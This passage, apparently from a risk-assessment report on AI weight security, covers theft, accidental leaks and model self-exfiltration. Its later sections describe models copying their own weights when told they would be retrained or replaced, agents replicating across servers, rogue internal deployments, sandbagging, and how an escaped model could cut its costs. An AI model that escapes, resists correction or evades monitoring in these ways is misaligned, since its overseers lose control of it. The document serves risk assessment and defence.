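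Anthropic said the intruders did not touch model weights or the code of its AI systems, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report and thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

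If Cathedral did hold back, as it says, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence of whether a thief could have reached them. The speed of the intrusion is more informative. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, weeks and dollars, and agents can now do some of an attacker's work in hours. An assessor who uses the 2024 table should consider whether an attacker with an OC2 budget can now do what the table expects of OC3. For attacks through an organisation's outside services, that would raise the score from 2 to 4.

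### Why silence is weak evidence

The theft of model weights can go unnoticed because the thief takes a copy. The originals stay on the developer's servers, and a thief who runs the copy privately never has to reveal it. RAND noted that most advanced, long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts added that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An estimate that counted only detected attacks would therefore be too low.

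The absence of public reports of a theft is decent evidence against theft by someone who would probably reveal it, but very weak evidence against theft by someone who would keep it secret. If an assessor starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that a state has stolen a certain model, and thinks that such a theft would have become public by now one time in ten, the lack of reports should lower the suspicion only to about 28 per cent. If the suspected thief is instead a criminal group that would probably demand a ransom or advertise the model for sale, the assessor might think that the theft would have become public eight times in ten. The lack of reports should then lower the same 30 per cent suspicion to about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the lack of reports should always lower a given suspicion more when the theft would have been more likely to become public.

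A lack of reported thefts is not a sign that theft has taken place either, because leading models are large and a developer that watches its outgoing traffic has a real chance of noticing a copy leave. An assessor can learn more from the developer's records of who read the weights, and from tests in which hired attackers try to steal them, than from the lack of reports.

### Theft of research know-how

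Ding's files and Anthropic's chat messages are examples of secrets that are valuable to a rival but contain no weights. In July 2026 RAND extended its method to one kind of these secrets, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker, identified 44 routes, again in nine categories, and defined five insight security levels. Twenty experts took part in the study.

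A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, a design document, a slide shown to executives and the memories of a dozen researchers. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. The experts pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Protections that rely on the size of the weights would not prevent such a leak.

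The weak points also differ between the two studies. In the 2024 study, amateurs scored 1 on every human-intelligence route to the weights. In the 2026 study, the experts rated human and other non-technical routes as highly feasible for all five classes, because employees may give information away without being bribed. The scores are not strictly comparable, since the 2026 experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers converted to a five-point scale.

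A developer that wants to keep its insights secret also has to protect its weights, because the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. But protecting the weights is not enough to protect the insights. For example, according to 凤凰网, the chat messages that Cathedral's agents reached included discussions of advanced AI models.

Stolen know-how does not give thieves a working model, but they can apply it to every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A thief who stole it before it was published could have greatly improved any language model they were able to train. A training method is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal gang would usually prefer to steal the weights,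 while a well-equipped rival company might prefer the method.

The report cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. It could close that gap by stealing the leader's methods, without buying more chips.

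### Does theft matter less when open-weight models are close behind?

Some people argue that guarding weights is hardly worth the cost, because a free model of similar ability will be available within months. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's adoption of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. The wait for a comparable free model changes with every release and may differ between abilities. An assessor therefore needs a current estimate of that wait for the ability a thief would want, such as hacking, as well as for general performance.

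The argument is sound for a model that is already on sale and for thieves with ordinary aims. A fraudster gains little from a few months' advantage and can avoid the risk of prison by waiting. Fewer people will therefore try to steal the model, which lowers the probability of theft as well as the harm.

It is much weaker where even a short lead is valuable. If a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, the most dangerous period is before software companies have fixed them. An attacker with stolen weights could exploit those flaws during that period, and even three months is a long time to be able to do so. A state could also use the model for AI research during that time and keep the results after open-weight models had caught up.

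The gap between open-weight models and publicly available closed models also understates the lead a thief could gain. Developers hold stronger models for months before release, and some, like the research model in the July incident, are for internal use. If a thief took a model six months before its release and open-weight models matched it three months after release, the thief's lead would be nine months. A thief with lasting access to the developer's systems could keep a lead by taking the next model as well.

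Finally, distillation may partly explain why open-weight models are so close to closed ones. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used data from American models to train R1 and Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download. If American developers stop distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind, which would make the weights of closed models more worth stealing.

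## Estimating the risk of accidental release

To estimate the risk of accidental release, an assessor considers in how many places a mistake could expose the weights, how likely the developer is to catch the mistake in time, and how often people have made such mistakes before. The assessor can't estimate this risk by rating an attacker's budget and skill, because an accidental release has no attacker.

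### How it happens

The simplest way to release a model by accident is to leave storage open. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that in March 2026 anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's website without logging in. The system made every upload public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some documents. Anthropic learned of the problem from a journalist. A developer can prevent this by making uploads private by default, and can catch files it missed by regularly trying to open its own storage from outside. Such checks need to be frequent because AI coding tools now make it much easier for strangers to find exposed files.

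People also publish files to the wrong place. In December 2025 an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent directory, a folder that contains other folders, to Hugging Face, according to Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. Such an upload can publish everything stored alongside the intended files. This mistake is best caught just before the upload becomes public, when a second person can compare the files and the destination with what the company approved.

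A developer could also ship weights inside a product. In the nearest example, at the end of March 2026, Anthropic published a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that contained a 59.8-megabyte debugging file (VentureBeat, *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*, 2026). The file appeared to point to a downloadable archive of the tool's source code (Noles, *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, 2026). An automated check of the finished package against a list of permitted files would have caught the debugging file.

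According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, the safeguards failed to catch this file, even though a similar mistake had exposed the code of an early version of the tool in February 2025. The safeguards would probably have caught a leading model's weights, because the weights would have made the package thousands of times larger. A small model designed to run on a phone would be easier to miss.

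Finally, a partner may have a copy that nobody is tracking. Cloud companies, outside testers and trial customers can all make the mistakes above, and the developer's checks on its own storage won't find them. The developer can best reduce this risk before sharing a copy, by asking whether the partner needs the weights or could use the model over the internet instead. When a trial ends, the developer should confirm that the partner has deleted its copy, which requires a register of who holds one.

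Accidental release gives outsiders access to a model, so it doesn't include the configuration errors that let Anthropic's test agents onto the internet and gave them access to other people's systems.

### LLaMA and Mistral

The two best-known leaks of weights, the ones RAND had in mind, both seem to have come from people outside the company who had permission to hold a copy, so probably neither was an accident.

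Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. The New York Times (2023) reported that LLaMA went to 4,000 researchers outside the company, though perhaps not all of them had it before the leak. On 3 March someone posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. An engineer compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

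The best evidence of who was responsible comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model and published an interview about it under the name shawwn. While downloading the torrent, Presser found that it included a working link to Meta's servers. Presser believed this was a personal link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, who then leaked the model and included the link by mistake.

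That is a reasonable inference, but a link shows only whose access someone used. The applicant could have forwarded it to a friend, or someone could have taken it from the applicant's email. Meta could presumably have looked up the link in its records, but it refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. It said publicly that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This could describe an approved researcher who passed the weights on, or someone who lied to get approval, which would be theft by deception.

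Meta could not get the weights back. It shut off the link within two hours of Presser telling people about it. Presser decided to respond, and about 90 minutes later had put a full copy on another company's servers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta also asked GitHub, a code-hosting site, to remove a copy for copyright infringement.

The Mistral model appeared in January 2024, also on 4chan, under the name Miqu. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company was known for releasing models without fanfare. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a quantised version, which stored the weights less precisely to save space, and it carried a watermark that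 may have helped Mistral to trace it. Mensch called it an old model, but in most early tests by users it equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mensch's account is more specific than anything Meta said, although a company has an obvious reason to prefer that the culprit work for someone else. It also doesn't establish what the employee believed. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the employee may have honestly thought that Mistral wouldn't mind. In that case, the leak would have been a mistake about permission, which is closer to an accident.

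If these accounts are right, both recipients already had the weights legitimately, so "theft" fits poorly too. Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act lists "accidental model leakage", "unauthorised releases" and "model theft" separately, and both leaks are best recorded as unauthorised releases.

The risk of an unauthorised release, like that of insider theft, grows with the number of people who have access. If each of 4,000 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one will do so is about 98 per cent. With ten recipients, it is about 1 per cent. Checking for errors would not change either figure, because the recipients would be passing the weights on deliberately.

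### Exposures by mistake, and which involved weights

The clearest case of weights getting out by mistake is Microsoft's WizardLM-2, in April 2024. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the model for anyone to download, and Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. The team hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere before Microsoft deleted the model.

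A Microsoft team released a model's weights without completing the company's approval process. The accident is unusual because the team meant to publish the model. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before any model could be published. A hosting account that refused uploads without a recorded approval would have stopped the release.

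Other slips have happened just before planned open releases. In July 2024 the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 820 gigabytes, appeared on Hugging Face by accident and then on 4chan, according to GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. In 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, developers shared screenshots of since-deleted model pages with that name. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* described them as a sign of the coming release, but the screenshots are not evidence that anyone downloaded weights from those pages.

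| Exposure | What became public | Did it include weights? |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The model, without a required safety test | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | The model, just before its planned release | Yes, according to a newsletter |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Source code of an early version | None reported |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Model pages, just before the planned release | Not established |
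| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | A parent directory, before the planned release | Not established |
| Anthropic's website system, March 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft about a new model | No, according to Anthropic's description |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code | No |

None of these cases from 2025 and 2026 is a confirmed release of weights that a developer meant to keep closed. The list is surely incomplete, since a company that secures a publicly accessible folder before anyone notices has little reason to announce it.

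The two cases that did involve weights are an imperfect guide to the risk at a closed-weight developer. Both companies were publishing models on purpose, so their staff had public accounts and a routine for uploading very large files to them. On a site like Hugging Face, an upload of 820 gigabytes does not look unusual. A closed-weight developer can avoid much of this risk by ensuring that the accounts it uses to publish files never have access to its weights.

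### Estimating a rate from few events

An assessor who knows of no accidental release among comparable developers can still put an upper bound on the rate. Suppose accidents happen independently, at a steady rate of *r* per developer-year (ten developers observed for six years make 60 developer-years). The chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is then e^(−*rn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n* per developer-year.

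For 60 clean developer-years, the upper bound is 3/60, or 5 per cent a year. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate above 5 per cent would make the clean record surprising. A 5 per cent rate would still mean an accident about every two years among ten developers. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take 300 clean developer-years, or thirty years of observing all ten.

When events have occurred, a larger number replaces the 3 in the formula, about 4.7 for one event and 7.8 for three. The result depends on how the assessor classifies past cases. If the assessor counts LLaMA, Mistral and WizardLM-2 as accidents within the same 60 developer-years, the best estimate becomes 3/60, or 5 per cent a year, and the upper bound rises to about 13 per cent. None of the three is a close match for a closed-weight developer that gives copies to nobody, because two probably came from recipients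 of copies and the third came from a team that intended to publish.

Developers also differ, so sixty years without an accident at careful companies are poor evidence about a careless one. Accidents are not always independent either, since several companies may use the same publishing tool with the same unsafe default. Where records allow, counting the occasions when an error could occur is better than counting years. If 600 uploads to public sites produced no accident, the upper bound is 0.5 per cent per upload, or about 10 per cent a year for a team that makes 20 uploads a year.

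Exposures of other files can also help estimate the risk. Anthropic had three publicly known exposures in about 14 months, or roughly 2.6 a year. If one in a hundred involved weights, the risk of accidental release would be about 2.6 per cent a year. That fraction is invented, and the real one depends on how well the developer separates its weights from its website and software packages.

#### Why the bound works badly for theft

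A clean record helps in estimating the risk only if an accident would have become known. Accidental releases to the public usually do, because the people who find the files talk about them. An intern at another company announced the Claude Code leak on social media within hours of the faulty version's release, according to VentureBeat. *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it.

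A thief has good reason to keep quiet, so a theft may never become public. If only a fraction *d* of events become public, the upper bound is 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. If one theft in ten would become public, as in the earlier example of theft by a state, sixty developer-years without a reported theft give an upper bound of 50 per cent a year, which is too loose to be much use.

Some accidental releases also go unnoticed. A folder may be publicly accessible for a week, and the one stranger who finds it may copy the weights and tell nobody.

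### How a deliberate open-weight release differs

After an accidental release, strangers have the same access as they would after a deliberate one. The differences lie in what happened beforehand.

In a deliberate release, someone with the authority to publish the weights has decided to do so and has had the chance to test the model with release in mind. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss several times for more safety testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. It released the models in August 2025 with the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which describes them and the company's approach to their safety.

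The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, complained that Meta and DeepSeek do not visibly consider what would happen if someone retrained their open models to do harm. A closed model released by accident may therefore have had more testing than some models released on purpose. But the developer may have designed those tests assuming that it would run the model itself, with monitoring and the power to close a user's account.

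A developer can decide not to publish a model that does badly in testing, but an accident can release any model, including one the developer considers too dangerous to publish. An assessor can judge the likely harm by asking whether the developer would have published the model. Meta was about to publish Llama 3.1 405B, so the early leak probably did little harm. Leaking an internal model that lacks safeguards and is unusually good at hacking could do more harm than a theft by a single criminal group, because every such group could download the model.

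## Estimating the risk of self-exfiltration

None of the incidents described so far was a confirmed self-exfiltration, so assessors have no past rate to start from. They have to estimate the risk by identifying each step a model would need to take and using tests of whether models can and would take it.

### The chain of steps

First, the model has to try to exfiltrate itself. It then has to reach its own weights, which may be on a different machine from the one where it runs commands, and get them out before anyone notices and stops the transfer. Finally, it has to find computing power elsewhere and keep running there.

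An assessor can give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the four together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is inclined to try. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the weights, the weights then have a 10 per cent chance of leaving unnoticed, and the copy has a 30 per cent chance of finding computing power and staying in operation. The chance that all four happen is

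0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003,

or three in ten thousand. These numbers are invented to show the method. By the definition used here, self-exfiltration is complete after the third step, so its probability is 0.001, and the fourth step affects how much harm follows. A copy that never runs is still a file of weights on somebody else's server, where its owner may find it.

The usual mistake is to treat the steps as independent. The last three all depend on the model's skill, since a model that is better at breaking into systems will usually also be better at hiding a transfer and setting up a server. If a more capable model doubles each of those three probabilities, the result is

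0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0024.

That is eight times the first figure, although no single step has more than doubled.

| Step | First model | More capable model | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries | 0.05 | 0.05 | Tests of inclination; conduct in real work |
| It reaches its weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | Hacking tests against the developer's own systems |
| It gets them out unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.2 | Trials of the developer's monitoring |
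| It finds computing power and keeps running | 0.3 | 0.6 | Replication tests |
| All four | 0.0003 | 0.0024 | |

Uncertainty about a model's skill causes a similar problem. If the assessor thinks the two columns are equally likely to be right, the risk is the average of the two results, 0.00135. Averaging each step before multiplying gives about 0.0010, a quarter too low. The assessor should therefore calculate the result for the whole chain in each column before averaging.

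Repeated attempts also raise the risk. A developer may run thousands of agents on one model, and if the model is inclined to try, many of them may do so. With the first set of numbers, each attempt has a 0.006 chance of getting through the last three steps. Over 500 independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 95 per cent of the time, and the overall risk would rise to just under the 5 per cent chance that the model is inclined to try at all. A developer that catches an early failure can shut the model down before most of the other attempts, so an assessor should ask how reliably the developer notices failed attempts as well as successful ones.

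### Tests of ability

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, is a good starting point. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying a copy and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 task families, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

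That score allowed the model ten tries at each task and counted a single success as a pass. If the tries are independent, a model with only a 7 per cent chance of success per try has a better than even chance of passing. An agent inside a company might not get ten tries, because the first failure could raise an alarm. The institute also scored the tasks separately, so the results don't show how often a model could complete them all in a row. Multiplying the scores wouldn't show this either, for the reason given above.

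Other researchers have tested the whole process, usually with some obstacles removed. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave agents a target machine they could already access. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, made a working copy of itself in 70 per cent of trials.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added a break-in to the task. They told an agent to hack a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights were on their developers' servers, so they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

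| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
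| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its rate of 33 per cent covers only the other 36. Leaving out refusals is right for the later steps of the chain, where the model is assumed to be trying, but it means that 33 per cent is not the chance that GPT-5.4 does what it is told.

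The three Claude models broke into the server in 108 of their 109 counted runs, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent came almost entirely from improvements in copying the weights and getting the copies running. Opus 4 moved the weights in only eight runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32, but only six of its copies answered requests. The high break-in rate also suggests that the servers were easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness, no further defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them.

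In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy then attacked a server in Finland and copied itself there, and the new copy did the same to a server in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

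These results are mainly evidence about the last step of the chain. The researchers told the agent to make the copy, so they did not test whether it would try unprompted. The weights were within its reach, and nobody was trying to catch it. Even the last step was easier than it would be in practice, because the agent was given the address of a server with suitable chips. Air and colleagues thought that finding such servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test whether the agent could do this.

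The second and third steps depend on the developer's own systems, so the best evidence about them would come from trials in which a model tries to get past those systems. Little such evidence is public, but a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety, sometimes describes a relevant episode. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped a sandbox, but did not move any weights. An assessor could reasonably raise the estimate for the second step after reading that, although escaping a test environment is still some way from reaching the storage where the weights are.

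The final step also matters for the other two risks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) is an early study of whether models can earn money, buy computing power and install themselves on new machines. It did not require a model to be able to exfiltrate its weights, because someone else might leak or steal them. A thief who runs a stolen model carelessly could lose control of it, and the model would then have only the last of the four steps left.

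### Tests of inclination

The evidence on whether a model would try without instruction is thinner, and the results depend heavily on the set-up.

The highest figures come from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, then tested whether it would exfiltrate its weights. According to Air and colleagues, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The researchers had given the model a reason to escape, and the large gap suggests that this reason mattered more than any general tendency to do so. In another 2024 study, Meinke and colleagues told models that they would be replaced, and the models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server.

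More than half of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 tried to replicate themselves when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two similar scenarios. In one, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, and in the other, which is newer, an automated process keeps shutting the agent's services down. Starting more copies is a sensible response to both, and one a human engineer might choose. Copying becomes self-exfiltration only if the agent puts a copy, without permission, on a machine that the developer doesn't control. These tests are therefore better evidence about whether agents respect resource limits than about whether they would escape.

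At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Over the previous two years, the success rate of models it asked to perform self-replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent. Ability rose in those tests without a matching rise in inclination, which is the best reason for keeping the first step separate from the other three.

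An assessor can reconcile these results by making the first probability depend on the situation. It should be low for a model doing ordinary work, because the institute's tests are the closest match to that situation. It should be higher for a model that has learned its developer is about to retrain or replace it, because that resembles the conditions of the 2024 experiments. It is hard to say how much higher, because those experiments used old models and staged situations, and developers have changed their training since then.

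Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may pass a test partly because it behaves better when observed. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

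For these reasons, a single figure such as 0.05 looks more precise than it is. If the assessor can only narrow the first probability to between 0.001 and 0.1, and keeps the other three probabilities from the first example, the risk per attempt is between 6 and 600 in a million. It is more honest to report that range and explain that nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty about the model's inclination.

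### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the most detailed public argument that a company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. It covers harm from misalignment in general rather than self-exfiltration specifically. But a misaligned model could cause such harm by escaping, so a sound argument about misalignment in general would also cover the most serious escapes.

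In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models the company had deployed by that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's argument has much the same structure as the chain above. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the skill to do serious harm without getting caught. It also considers them very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that is present in every situation. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends mostly on the first two claims.

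In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

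Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but according to METR it removed nothing, and its comments led only to clearer wording and some improvements in method, without changing the conclusions. The reviewers had access to non-public material, so their doubts about monitoring deserve more weight than an outsider's would. However, they did not investigate the models or the monitoring directly, so their agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence.

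A policymaker who is told that the risk is low also needs to know why. If it is low because models are reliably aligned, the first step in the chain is improbable and may stay so as models improve. If it is low because models lack the skill, the later steps are improbable, but they become more likely together when a developer releases a more capable model. An estimate that relies on this lack of skill therefore needs a date and a plan for revising it.

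There are already signs that estimates of this risk need to be revised often. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns automating AI research, not escape, but a model that can do much of an AI researcher's work has many of the skills it would need to find its own weights and get them running elsewhere.

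### When a model has no need to leave

An agent with wide access inside an AI company already has most of what it would need to find outside, including powerful computers that someone else pays for, working credentials, and human and AI colleagues who expect it to be there. If it left, it would give these up and risk being discovered during the transfer. The copy would also become outdated, as Leike expected, while an agent that stayed could influence later models.

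A model could weaken the company's monitoring, as in the scenario Cotra described. It could also run unapproved jobs on the company's chips, alter the data used to train a successor, or deliberately do poor work on safety research, a little at a time across many tasks, which Anthropic's report calls "diffuse sandbagging".

Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. Its report claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use of its models than from use inside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the document, lists an episode in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The episode is evidence that a developer can overlook agents on its own systems, though not that the agents did anything wrong.

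METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from rogue deployments, which broadly means agents running inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to summaries of the study, agents could start small rogue deployments but not robust ones. If so, a developer that looked for a rogue deployment in early 2026 would have had a good chance of shutting it down. But the finding is nine months old and predates the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access inside the company.

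An attempt at self-exfiltration is strong evidence that something is badly wrong with a model, but the absence of attempts is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a misaligned model might not have tried to leave. The arithmetic is the same as for unreported thefts. If an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model would act against its developer, and only one in twenty such models would have made a noticeable attempt to leave by now, seeing no attempt should reduce the suspicion only to about 9.5 per cent.

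Escape attempts may also become a weaker signal as models improve. A clumsy model might try to leave and get caught, while a more capable one might recognise that it has more to gain by staying. Fewer attempts from one generation to the next could then mean better alignment or better judgement, and counting attempts would not show which. A developer that treats escape as its main warning sign should also look for signs inside its own network, such as jobs nobody ordered, agents collecting credentials they don't need, or communication between agents that are supposed to be isolated.

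However, a model that expects its developer to delete or retrain it may be better off leaving, because it would lose its position inside the company anyway and a copy elsewhere could preserve it. An agent that has established itself inside may also be better placed to take the weights out later, so a rogue deployment raises the chances of the second and third steps. An assessor who finds a rogue deployment should therefore raise the estimate for self-exfiltration, even if the model hasn't tried to leave.

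### Are the tests too contrived, and could a large model hide?

Sceptics object that models try to escape only in situations researchers have built to make them try. When a model reads invented documents about its retraining and then finds its weights within reach, escape is the obvious next step in the scenario. The model may be playing the role the scenario suggests, or trying to make sense of unclear instructions. The 0.5 per cent rate in the control condition of the Claude 3 Opus experiment and the UK institute's finding of no spontaneous attempts both support this view.

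*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the most worrying behaviour appears only in deliberately constructed stress tests, but argues that the researchers who run them cannot fully explain why it emerges or confidently prevent it. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't justify using the 80 per cent figure as a forecast. An artificial test can show that a model is capable of the behaviour under some conditions. To estimate how likely the behaviour is in real use, an assessor also needs to know how often those conditions occur there, and nobody has measured this.

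The incidents of 2026 strengthen the reply, because no researcher had designed those tests to provoke attacks on real companies. The agents seem to have taken their assigned tasks too far, which suggests that the most likely reason for self-exfiltration may also be mundane. An agent might copy its weights to another machine because a job would finish sooner there, without any wish to be free. Tests that threaten a model with replacement would not detect self-exfiltration of this kind.

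The second objection is about cost. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two chips Qwen3.5-122B needs would cost $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A leading model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 such chips just to hold them, which would cost about $550,000 to $880,000 a year at the same prices. The model would have to earn or steal that much without attracting the attention of the chips' owners. It could avoid the rent by hacking machines, but only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable chips, and their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

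The cost is an obstacle, though a smaller one than it first seems, and it justifies a lower figure for the last step when the model is very large. Plenty of legitimate customers rent 25 chips, so a cloud company would not find the order strange if the bill was paid. A copy also doesn't have to run all year to do harm. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

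The size of the smallest dangerous model is falling too. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip at $1 to $2 an hour, matched GPT-5.4 in the replication test. Air and colleagues suggest that an escaped system could lower its costs by distilling itself into a smaller model or switching to a different one. If an agent moved only its harness and ran it on an open-weight model, it would not have to move terabytes of data. That would not count as self-exfiltration, and a developer watching only for its own weights would not detect it.

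## Matching controls to threats

A control is any measure that makes a theft, an accidental release or a self-exfiltration less likely or less harmful. Developers designed most of their controls to stop thieves. Some of these also hinder self-exfiltration or catch mistakes that could lead to an accidental release, but no control in the table below is strong against all three risks.

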